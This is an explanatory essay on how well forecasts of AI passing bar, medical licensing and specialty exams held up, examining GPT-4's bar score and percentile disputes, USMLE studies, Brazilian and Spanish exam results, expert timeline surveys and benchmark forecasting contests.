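The result came out with GPT-4 itself on 14 March 2023, about eleven weeks after the forecast. Katz had joined the testing of a pre-release version after the first paper appeared, so the forecasters produced the evidence that settled their own forecast. Their two new co-authors, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo, worked at Casetext, a legal software company that was launching an assistant for lawyers built on GPT-4. Katz and colleagues reported these scores:

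| Part | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 116 | 157 | 200 |
| Essays | 60 | 84 | 120 |
| Performance test | 37 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 213 | 297 | 400 |

GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It scored above the human average in five of the seven subjects and below it in constitutional law and torts. OpenAI searched the model's training data for the test questions and reported finding none.

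GPT-3.5 did worse on the newer practice exam, scoring 45.1%. It scored 45.7% in evidence and torts, the two subjects it had passed in December. The earlier figures came from the best combination of instructions and settings, and the questions were different. Either difference could explain the drop, but the drop suggests that those two passes were weak evidence of GPT-3.5's ability in these subjects.

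For the written parts, the researchers used the real July 2022 exam questions but changed the format slightly. Human candidates receive all the sub-questions of an essay question at once, but the models wrote fuller answers when they received one at a time, so the researchers split the questions up and lightly reworded them. They did the same with the performance test.

Two of the authors, a tenured law professor and a practising lawyer, then marked the answers together. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers", which are real candidates' answers published by state examiners, and tried to mark conservatively. They also showed samples to other lawyers, who gave the same or higher marks. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays, where 4 is usually a pass. Its marks ranged from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence. It miscalculated how to distribute the assets of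 an invalid trust, and it misapplied the rule against perpetuities, a notoriously difficult limit on how long property can stay tied up.

GPT-4's results on the performance test surprised the researchers more. The test supplies a file of facts and a small library of invented law, and candidates must use only that law, even where it contradicts what they know. The researchers expected this to be hard for a model trained on huge amounts of real law. In one task, a client wanted to annul a marriage, and the fictional states of Franklin and Columbia had different rules. GPT-4 correctly concluded that Columbia's law applied, and that a Franklin court could end the marriage but could not divide property outside Franklin. ChatGPT got both points wrong.

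GPT-4 would still have passed in most states if the markers had been too generous by 27 of the 200 points for the written parts. It had 157 points from multiple choice, so it needed another 113 to reach 270. The published points match a simple proportion (4.2 out of 6 is 70%, and 70% of 120 is 84), so 113 points corresponds to an average mark of about 3.4. The markers gave it 4.2. The written parts did affect the result, because with ChatGPT's marks for them, GPT-4 would have had 254 points and failed everywhere.

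The forecast therefore came true on either reading, but the multiple-choice result is more certain because it was marked against an answer key. The result for the whole exam relies on marks given by the forecasters themselves. *In January, ChatGPT Failed The Bar*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, correctly noted the day after the launch that the low end of the estimate had proved accurate, but the range started at zero months, so no pass could have come too early for it. Bommarito and Katz deserve more credit for expecting a pass within 18 months when the best model they had tested got half the questions wrong.

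### The 90th percentile of which candidates?

OpenAI said GPT-4 had passed the bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, and it was the ranking that made headlines. The Volokh Conspiracy's post restated this as the 90th percentile of bar takers "nationwide".

NCBE, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles for it. Martínez (2023), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, set out to discover where the number came from. Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, found no source for it in OpenAI's technical report. An early draft of the GPT-4 bar exam paper mentioned it only in a footnote, which referred to a chart of the kind that is generally available online. The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois and predate its adoption of the UBE, though the old exam was similar. The chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, close to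 the 298 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. (The published paper's total is 297.)

February is an unusual time to take the bar exam. Most law graduates sit it in July, and many of those who come in February have already failed. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
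|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

All of these are approximate. The July chart needs the fewest assumptions, since it only replaces one month's candidates with another's. It still includes people repeating the exam, about 23% of July candidates nationally.

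There was no chart for first-time candidates, so Martínez estimated one. Their average multiple-choice score was 143.8. Examiners scale the written parts to have about the same average, so he doubled this figure to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He then assumed that scores follow a bell curve and calculated its standard deviation from New York's pass rate. A value of about 34 points reproduces his result. GPT-4's score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, ahead of about 62% of first-time candidates.

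Comparing GPT-4 only with people who passed excludes everyone who scored below 270, about 30% of first-time candidates on this curve. GPT-4 scored higher than 62 of every 100 first-time candidates. Without the 30 who failed, it scored higher than 32 of the remaining 70, or about 45%. This matches the figure in the paper's results section. The abstract gives 48%, which seems slightly too high for this method. By either figure, GPT-4 scored about as well as a typical candidate who passed.

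The 15% figure for the written parts is the most striking and the least secure. Martínez got it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on those parts, as if they had all failed the exam. He acknowledges that some would have passed because of good multiple-choice scores. GPT-4's written score of 140 is only five points above this cut-off, so a small change in its score would change its rank a lot. He calculates that if the true score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall below the 5th percentile of people who passed.

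People also easily confuse the comparison groups. GPT-4 ranked in the 48th and 15th percentiles among people who passed the exam, but Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* gives those figures as its rank among first-time test takers.

A more basic problem with ranking a model on this exam is that candidates only need to pass, and a higher score gains them almost nothing. In a talk reported by Alexander (2024) in *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compared them to someone who has to run a mile in seven minutes to pass a military fitness test, and who may be able to run much faster but has no reason to train for it. A percentile on the bar exam partly measures how far beyond the pass mark people bothered to prepare.

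### Were the essay marks reliable?

Martínez also checked the scores behind the percentiles. He ran the multiple-choice part 50 times, with five settings for how much the model varies its answers, and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. Changing the instructions made more difference. GPT-4 scored 70.9% (about 150 points on the exam's scale) when he simply told it to answer the question, and 79.5% (about 164 points) when he added sample questions with worked answers. Even the lower score is well above the passing range. Martínez, who was not one of the forecasters, had therefore confirmed that GPT-4 passed this part and that it did not need clever instructions to do so.

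He could not confirm the written scores in the same way, and he found three differences between the authors' marking and the official procedure. Official markers use a rubric, which lists the points to look for and what each is worth. The authors instead used Maryland's representative good answers, which Maryland describes as neither average passes nor necessarily perfect. Maryland doesn't say what marks those answers received, so it is hard to say whether an answer of similar quality deserves, for example, a 4 or a 6.

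Official markers also train for the work and practise together on 30 essays until they mark consistently. The authors were experts in law but reported no training in marking bar exams. They also knew that they were marking a machine's essays. The other lawyers who looked at samples did not know this, but they also had no rubric. A fully blind test might be difficult to arrange; Katz told Molander that the near absence of typing errors in GPT-4's essays was an obvious giveaway.

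Martínez had another reason for suspicion. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam but only 40 points higher on the LSAT, the entrance test for law schools. It did not improve at all on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school. Since half of the bar exam is writing, it is odd that GPT-4 improved most there. An error in OpenAI's bar exam percentile may be part of the explanation.

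GPT-4's pass still stands because, as Martínez accepts, the essay marks would have to be wildly inaccurate to bring its score below 270. His criticism is of the claim that GPT-4 outperformed nine in ten candidates, and it seems right. He also thinks the improvement over GPT-3.5 was real and impressive. His method lowers GPT-3.5's percentile too, from about the 10th to the 2nd among first-time candidates.

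The original researchers rejected his conclusion about the percentile, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). In the 2024 version of their paper, Katz and colleagues concede that they could not replicate the official marking. They argue that, given their caution and the outside opinions, an error large enough to change their conclusions is unlikely, and they invite readers to judge the answers, which they have published in full. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that GPT-4 passed, but it doesn't address which candidates belong in the comparison. OpenAI didn't address this either. When Live Science asked about the findings, a spokesperson pointed to an appendix of the technical report, where the relevant line says only that Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre had run the exam.

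### Brazil's bar exam

Researchers in Brazil have tested a wider range of models, and they had the official rubrics for the written answers, which Katz and colleagues lacked. The Brazilian bar exam has two phases. Candidates first answer 80 multiple-choice questions and need 40 correct. Those who pass choose one of seven areas of law, draft a legal document such as a lawsuit or an appeal, and answer four shorter questions, needing 6 points out of 10.

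In *LegalScore*, Caparroz, Roitman and colleagues (2025) gave only the multiple-choice phase to 14 models available in late 2024. Each model took ten past exams. The paper's table shows that 137 of the 140 attempts reached the pass mark. The three failures were by GPT-3.5, Reka Core and Sabiá-3, a model trained specially for Brazil. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, got at least 62 questions right on every exam, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got at least 63. Gemini 1.5 Pro often declined to choose an answer, probably because it treated the imaginary case as a real legal problem, and the researchers had to remind it that it was a candidate.

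The same models did worse on other legal exams. Most fell short of the minimum on the first, multiple-choice stage of the exams for judges and public prosecutors, where questions more often concern court decisions and specialised rules. A forecast that AI will "pass a law exam" could therefore come true years earlier or later depending on the exam. The researchers nonetheless thought it reasonable to imagine that models would outperform human candidates on the whole bar exam, including the written phase, which the researchers had yet to test.

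Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, did test the written phase. They took three sittings from 2024 in all seven areas of law, which makes 21 exams, and gave them to four models:

| Model | Average out of 10 | Exams passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.93 | 21 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | 6.87 | 18 of 21 |
| Sabiá-3 | 6.55 | 16 of 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.21 | 5 of 21 |

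The Brazilian rubrics are very detailed. On a criminal law question about a convicted man who has died, an answer earns 0.35 points for saying that death ends his liability to punishment, 0.20 for the principle that punishment cannot pass to someone else, and 0.10 for citing a suitable article of law. A marker using such a rubric has less room for opinion than one who compares answers with a good sample answer.

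However, Pires and colleagues had an AI model, OpenAI's o1, mark the models' answers instead of a human examiner. They gave o1 the official rubric and told it to act as an examiner. To test it, they had it mark three real exams by human candidates. It gave 9.8 to an exam that had received a perfect 10 and 8.15 to one that had received the same score, but it gave 7.5 to an exam that had barely passed with 6.1.

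That last result is a concern, because a judge that marks too high near the pass mark will pass candidates who should fail. If o1 gave every model 1.4 points too many, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still pass 16 of the 21 exams, but GPT-4o would pass only nine, so Claude's passes look fairly solid and GPT-4o's much less so. The 1.4-point error is a harsh assumption to draw from a single exam, and o1 did not mark the other two too high. The researchers had no failed human exams, so nobody knows whether o1 would have given one a failing mark. They also didn't hold the models to the human limits of 150 lines for the legal document and 30 for each question.

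Some later models have scored no higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) compares five models in the same price range on these written questions, and their averages run from 5.50 to 7.02. Four of the five average above 6, though a model can do that and still fail some exams. The lower scores could come from testing cheap models, which developers sell alongside their best ones, or from stricter grading, rather than from AI becoming worse at law. The same five models scored 3.62 to 4.50 on questions from exams for judges, which test skills the job requires, such as making decisions.

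## Medical licensing exams

The first study of ChatGPT on the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) appeared in December 2022, the same month that Bommarito and Katz tested GPT-3.5 on the bar exam. News outlets soon reported that AI had passed the USMLE. Whether it had depends on which parts of the exam count and how markers score answers that don't choose a single option.

### What the three Steps test

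Step 1 covers the basic sciences behind medicine, such as how diseases develop and how drugs work. Students usually take it after two years of medical school. Step 2 tests whether they know enough to care for patients under supervision, and Step 3 tests whether a young doctor is ready to practise alone. According to USMLE's *Step 3 Exam Content*, some Step 3 questions are based on scientific abstracts or drug advertisements. As a rule of thumb, candidates need to answer about 60% of the questions correctly to pass a Step.

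Step 2 Clinical Skills, the discontinued exam in which actors played patients, also tested physical examination, according to MedSchoolCoach, a tutoring company. A forecast made in 2019 that AI would pass the USMLE therefore implied a machine that could physically examine a person. More than 90% of candidates passed Clinical Skills, which raised doubts about its usefulness, according to Osmosis' *USMLE® Step 2 CS and COMLEX-USA® Level 2-PE Canceled*. David Johnson says in USMLE's *Discontinuing Step 2 Clinical Skills* (2021) that cost, COVID-19 and doubts about the exam's value all contributed to the decision to end it, but that none was decisive alone.

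### ChatGPT's unclear answers

Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, started with 376 official sample questions that USMLE had released after ChatGPT's training data ended. They removed questions with images and entered the rest in three formats. Two doctors then marked each answer as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. In this table, the first figure leaves out the indeterminate answers, and the figure in brackets counts them as wrong:

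| Format | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options removed | 75.0% (45.4%) | 61.5% (54.1%) | 68.8% (61.5%) |
| Original multiple choice | 55.8% (36.1%) | 59.1% (56.9%) | 61.3% (55.7%) |
| Multiple choice, with reasons | 64.5% (41.2%) | 52.4% (49.5%) | 65.2% (59.8%) |

The commonly quoted range of 52.4% to 75% comes from the first figures. The 75% is the least like a real exam result, because ChatGPT had no options to choose from and the figure leaves out about four in ten of its answers. Human candidates get no marks for a question they don't answer. ChatGPT failed all three Steps when it was scored by that rule on the questions as candidates see them.

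The quoted range also comes from the version published in February 2023. In the December 2022 preprint, which listed ChatGPT as an author, Kung and colleagues reported scores of 51.9% to 68% and called the model "comfortably within the passing range". In the published version, they wrote that it "approaches" that range. They believed theirs was the first experiment to reach this level, though the British company Babylon had made a similar claim about a British exam in 2018.

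In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT answered 64.4% of their official Step 1 questions correctly, compared with the 36.1% that Kung's group found when counting unclear answers as wrong. On their questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank, ChatGPT scored only 44% for Step 1 and 42% for Step 2. Whether a forecast that ChatGPT would pass was judged correct could therefore depend on which study was used.

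USMLE (2023) replied in February that there was "insufficient evidence" that AI could pass its exams. The studies that tested AI had left out the exams' pictures, heart sounds and simulations. USMLE added that it "would not be surprised" to see models improve dramatically, but gave no date. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five weeks later.

### The examiners' objection

Researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), one of the exam's two sponsors, then ran their own test. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 all 377 sample questions on the USMLE website, including those with images it couldn't see. They asked each question three times in separate sessions. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right option and no other.

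Despite this strict rule, the model did better than in the Kung study. It scored 61% to 64% on Step 1, 68% to 72% on Step 2 and 58% to 64% on Step 3, where two of the three runs fell below 60%. It answered a fifth of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. It was weakest on a group of topics that includes biostatistics and research ethics, where it answered 32% of questions correctly, compared with 67% on other topics.

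Yaneva and colleagues concluded that these scores were consistent with passing Steps 1 and 2 but could not be called passes. Examiners build each real exam to the same specifications and adjust the scores statistically so that one pass mark works for every version. They assemble the public samples less strictly. The Step 3 sample was noticeably easier than a real exam and lacked its simulations. The researchers thought at least two of the three runs would probably have scored below 60% on a real Step 3.

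The NBME has an interest in defending its exam, but it also has data that outsiders lack, including how often human candidates got each question right. These data partly undermine the prediction about Step 3, which assumes that questions that are harder for people are also harder for ChatGPT. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for ChatGPT was only about 0.2 on Steps 1 and 2, and 0.03 on Step 3. A harder exam might therefore have lowered ChatGPT's score less than the examiners expected. The weak correlation also supports their broader point, because a pass mark set for people may not mean much for a model if different questions are difficult for it.

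They also pointed out that a bare pass is a poor result by human standards. On average, first-time candidates from accredited US medical schools score about two standard deviations above the pass mark. If their scores follow a bell curve, someone exactly at the pass mark ranks around the 2nd percentile.

### GPT-4's margin

GPT-4 made most of this argument unnecessary for the multiple-choice questions. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, tested it on the sample questions and on a larger set of official self-assessments that the NBME sells to students. They showed each model five example questions with answers first:

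| Question set | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessments (2,173 questions) | 53.6% | 86.7% | 33 |
| Sample exam (376 questions) | 58.8% | 86.7% | 28 |

Nori and colleagues describe the gain as more than 30 points on both sets, but their figures show a gain of 28 on the second. Without the examples, GPT-4 scored about 84% on each set. In one generation, OpenAI's models went from just under the pass mark to more than 20 points above it.

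The tested version of GPT-4 couldn't see images, but it correctly answered 70% to 80% of the questions that referred to one, which were about one in seven. One of these described a man who had had heartburn after late or spicy meals for ten years and referred to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose the right cause from the history alone. If it had got every image question wrong, it would still have scored about 76% on both sets of questions, so its pass didn't depend on them.

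Memorised answers are a more serious worry, since outsiders don't know what GPT-4 was trained on. When the researchers gave it part of a question, it reproduced the rest almost perfectly for 17% of the questions in SQuAD, a well-known reading test, but it never reproduced even half of a USMLE question. This check can miss memorised text, and the researchers worked at Microsoft and OpenAI, which both had a stake in the result. But the self-assessments were behind a paywall, and other researchers later reported that GPT-4 scored 87% on Spain's 2022 exam for doctors entering specialist training.

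GPT-4 was also better calibrated than GPT-3.5. Among answers given an average probability of 96%, 93% of GPT-4's were correct, compared with 55% of GPT-3.5's. Treating each of these answers as a 96% forecast gives a Brier score of about 0.07 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's score is worse than the 0.25 that would result from always forecasting 50%.

Nori and colleagues did not score GPT-4 on the Step 3 simulations and had no access to recent live exams. A forecast that AI would pass the USMLE's multiple-choice questions had come true by March 2023, but strictly speaking, a forecast that it would pass the whole exam had not.

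### Residents and eye specialists

Comparisons with doctors give a better idea of what a score means. In Israel, researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 849 residents on official exams in five specialties. *NEJM Medical Board Residency Exams Question Answering Benchmark* contains the questions, more than 100 for each specialty, and gives the pass mark as 65%. GPT-4 passed in internal medicine, general surgery, psychiatry and paediatrics. It narrowly failed obstetrics and gynaecology, according to *A New Milestone for ChatGPT*. GPT-3.5 failed all five exams and ranked below every resident in two, according to *LLMs Comparable Performance to Physicians on Medical Board Examination*.

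The comparison group is unusually good because it is large and made up of doctors at the relevant stage of training. The questions are less useful as a measure of medical work. Katz and Cohen's example is about which part of the stomach secretes the hormone ghrelin, a fact that a doctor can look up.

Thirunavukarasu, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology*, used a much smaller group. They took 87 questions without images from a textbook for Britain's specialist eye exam, which was not freely available online:

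| Who answered | Median score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 76% | 64–90% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | n/a |
| Three ophthalmology trainees | 68% | 66–72% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | n/a |
| Two junior doctors | 43% | 41–44% |

GPT-4 scored about the same as the ophthalmology trainees and above the exam's average pass mark of about 64%. It beat the junior doctors by 26 points, but the trainees are a fairer comparison because there were only two junior doctors and neither was training in ophthalmology. With 87 questions, chance alone could move GPT-4's score by about ten points either way, so the test can't show whether the typical specialist was really better than GPT-4.

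Later models scored higher than humans on larger question sets. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* covers 1,426 case questions from the medical website Medscape. Clinicians got 85.0% of them right, compared with 60.6% for GPT-3.5, 82.1% for GPT-4 Turbo and about 94% for o1.

### Old questions and new ones in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers measure progress with MedQA, a set of USMLE-style questions collected mostly from test-preparation sites. The best score on its US questions rose from 60.2% in 2022 to 94.7% in 2026, according to *From Small to Large* (2026). Even a model with 9 billion parameters now beats GPT-4's 2023 score. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.9% of 1,273 medical questions correctly in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). Scores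 this high leave almost no room to tell the best models apart.

Models still miss many questions in other sets. GPT-6 Sol scored 82.7% on MetaMedQA, another set of exam questions, in *Jev in Medicine* (2026). On PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, the best score has stayed around 81% since 2023. This may reflect the limits of the test more than those of the models, because a single human annotator agreed with the official answers only 78% of the time.

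A model may have seen old questions in training, so a new exam is a better test. Spain held its annual exam for specialist training places in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1 and eight months after it released GPT-4o. In *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty*, Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues gave both models 176 of the exam's questions, leaving out those with images. GPT-4o got 89.8% right and o1 got 92.6%. A panel of specialist teachers, who could consult textbooks, got 94.3%, and the average candidate got 56.6%.

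GPT-4o's score is close to the 87% that GPT-4 got on the 2022 exam, so new questions don't seem to have sharply lowered performance. The models' answers were also steadier than ChatGPT's had been in 2023. When the researchers asked "Are you sure?" after every answer, GPT-4o's total rose by two and o1's by one. These results don't rule out some help from memory, since new exams often test familiar facts, and they don't show how the models would perform on familiar questions that had been deliberately altered.

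Cases that require a diagnosis are harder for AI models than exam questions. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol answered nearly all the rheumatology questions from the Spanish exam correctly, but every model in the study did worse on descriptions of patients with rheumatic disease.

Abbas, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *An updated analysis of large language model performance on ophthalmology speciality examinations*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the official sample questions for Britain's eye exams, which have been public for years. Most of the models beat the top human candidate in recent sittings. On two questions, all six chose the same answer and it was marked wrong. One question described a patient with raised eye pressure and a family history of glaucoma, and the models all recommended eye drops. The official answer was a brain scan, because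 other signs didn't fit glaucoma and something might have been pressing on the optic nerve. Two glaucoma specialists called the models' reasoning superficial, and the mistake could have been dangerous in a real clinic. The other question was about a torn retina, and the specialist who reviewed it thought the models' answer was right and the official one wrong.

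## Surveys, contests and bets on exams and occupations

In 2016, four years before GPT-3, 352 machine learning researchers estimated when AI would outperform people at various tasks and jobs. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, explain that they asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a curve to each set of answers, and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in these years:

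| Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 |
| Working in retail | 2031 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 |

The job questions were about when machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, not whether anyone would use them, so a shop that still employs people in 2031 won't disprove the retail forecast. The survey also didn't name anyone to decide whether a milestone had been reached, so its numerical forecasts have no real resolution criterion. The essay forecast is easy to judge, because GPT-4 was getting passing marks on law essays by 2023. Retail and surgery will be harder, since both involve physical work and many different duties.

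The researchers expected their own job to be automated last of the four in the survey. Their median estimates, which varied with where they had studied, were 80 to 124 years until AI researchers were automated and 31 to 46 years for surgeons.

### How the dates moved

Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and 2,778 researchers answered the last of these rounds. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the results:

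| Milestone | Chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does every task better and more cheaply | 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| AI does every task better and more cheaply | 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| AI could automate every occupation | 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| AI could automate every occupation | 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both of the last two surveys, the dates for 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average date moved by one year.

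*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey by a different team, which asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The answer was 2060, two years later than the 2016 answer calculated in the same way, even though the 2016 survey had asked about every task, which is a harder target. The team also resurveyed 49 of the original researchers, whose combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, although a group that small could have shifted by chance.

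Yet in the same survey, the forecast date for an AI-written bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. The original paper gives 2049 for bestselling books, and the figures probably differ because Zhang and colleagues combined the individual curves by a different method. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts have to make judgements both when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they combine the curves. A forecast can therefore appear to move by years even if nobody has changed their mind.

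One of the survey's hardest milestones has already been reached. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2050 AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that another round in December 2024 put the date at about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solves the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

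### How the wording changed the answers

In each survey, half of the researchers named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance that it would be reached within, for example, 10, 20 or 50 years. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve, so they should agree. But in 2023, people who named years put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar gap. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues average them, which gives the widely quoted date of 2047.

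Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than the one for automating every task, which is surprising because an occupation is largely made up of tasks. The researchers may have been thinking about whether employers would adopt the machines, even though the question excluded this. They had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, which may have made full automation seem further away. Forecasts of when AI will do a junior lawyer's job could therefore differ by decades depending on whether the question is about the job or the tasks in it.

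Reports can also misstate what a question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's report on LEAP, its panel of AI experts, originally presented 23% as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario was the closest match, according to a correction discussed under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and still think that scenario very unlikely.

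### The MMLU contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest with much stricter terms. Forecasters on the site Hypermind predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU, whose subjects include accounting, law and medicine, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, so Steinhardt could check both their best guesses and their confidence.

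| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MMLU score was about 44% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to rise by 13 points in a year, and it rose by more than 23. Both the MMLU and MATH results fell outside the ranges that forecasters had given a 90% chance. If those ranges had been right and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%.

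The forecasters had some excuses. The prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. One participant later thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result. The record MATH score also came out on the day of the deadline, so a one-day delay would have made that forecast look much better. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected group of forecasters about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without the limit on range. They gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% by 2026, and it reached that level in 2022.

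MMLU is a useful but indirect test of forecasts about professional exams. Its score is an average across subjects, so a model could reach 67.5% overall while doing much worse in law.

In the second year, the Hypermind forecasters again gave almost no chance to the actual MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%. Steinhardt had publicly warned a year earlier that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing models would probably give 74.2% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). His own forecasts did better. He had given about a one-in-three chance to an MMLU score at least as high as GPT-4's, and he slightly overestimated MATH. Forecasters on Metaculus did about as well as he did. So AI scores were not impossible to predict, at least for people who had just seen how badly the first forecasts, for 2022, had gone.

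A contestant who commented on Steinhardt's results had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months, so outsiders who predict exam results are partly guessing what a few people at an AI company already know.

### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting events, mostly in politics and world affairs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with specialists in a tournament for 169 people. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But both underestimated progress on MMLU, MATH and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages), according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

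Superforecasters' good general record did not help them on the tournament's MATH question. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. Around the same time, a new model raised the best score from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt thinks the AI experts may have done better simply because they heard about this result before they had to answer. Superforecasters often start from past rates of change, which works well for elections and wars but is less reliable when one research paper can raise a score by 43 points.

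Four years later, AI was still advancing faster than forecasters expected. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. Todd reports that a model released that month had already reached three hours.

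Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored his own predictions too. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would get 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says one of his mistakes was expecting scores to rise by a similar number of points each year, when a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

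### Can people predict a model that already exists?

Forecasters might do badly because they misjudge how fast AI will improve or what it can already do. A quiz by Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, tested only how well people judge what AI can already do. Players read 28 tasks, such as choosing the best move in noughts and crosses or splitting a restaurant bill, and gave the probability that GPT-4, which had already been released, could do each one.

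Carlini scored the players by log loss, −ln *p*, the measure that scaling laws use for a language model's predictions. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.69. The players' average score was worse than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions, and better only on naming the capital of France and on an integration problem. Their average across all the questions was about 1.40, roughly the score of someone who gives the correct answer a 25% chance every time.

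Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a few players who were almost certain and wrong could account for much of the average. Players were therefore not necessarily wrong three-quarters of the time. These averages also don't show whether players overestimated or underestimated GPT-4, but they suggest that some bad forecasts about future models start with a poor understanding of the current one.

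### Bill Gates's biology exam

In mid-2022, Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to train an AI to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, without training it specifically on the questions. He chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as knowledge of facts. In his essay *The Age of AI Has Begun* (2023), he recalls that he expected the challenge to take the company two or three years.

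OpenAI's team came back in September. Gates watched the model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and then write answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave the exam a 5, the highest grade. The story is a good example of underestimating AI, and the outside marking makes it stronger evidence than a company's own claim. But Gates had staked no money and given no probability, and he published his expectation only after he knew the result.

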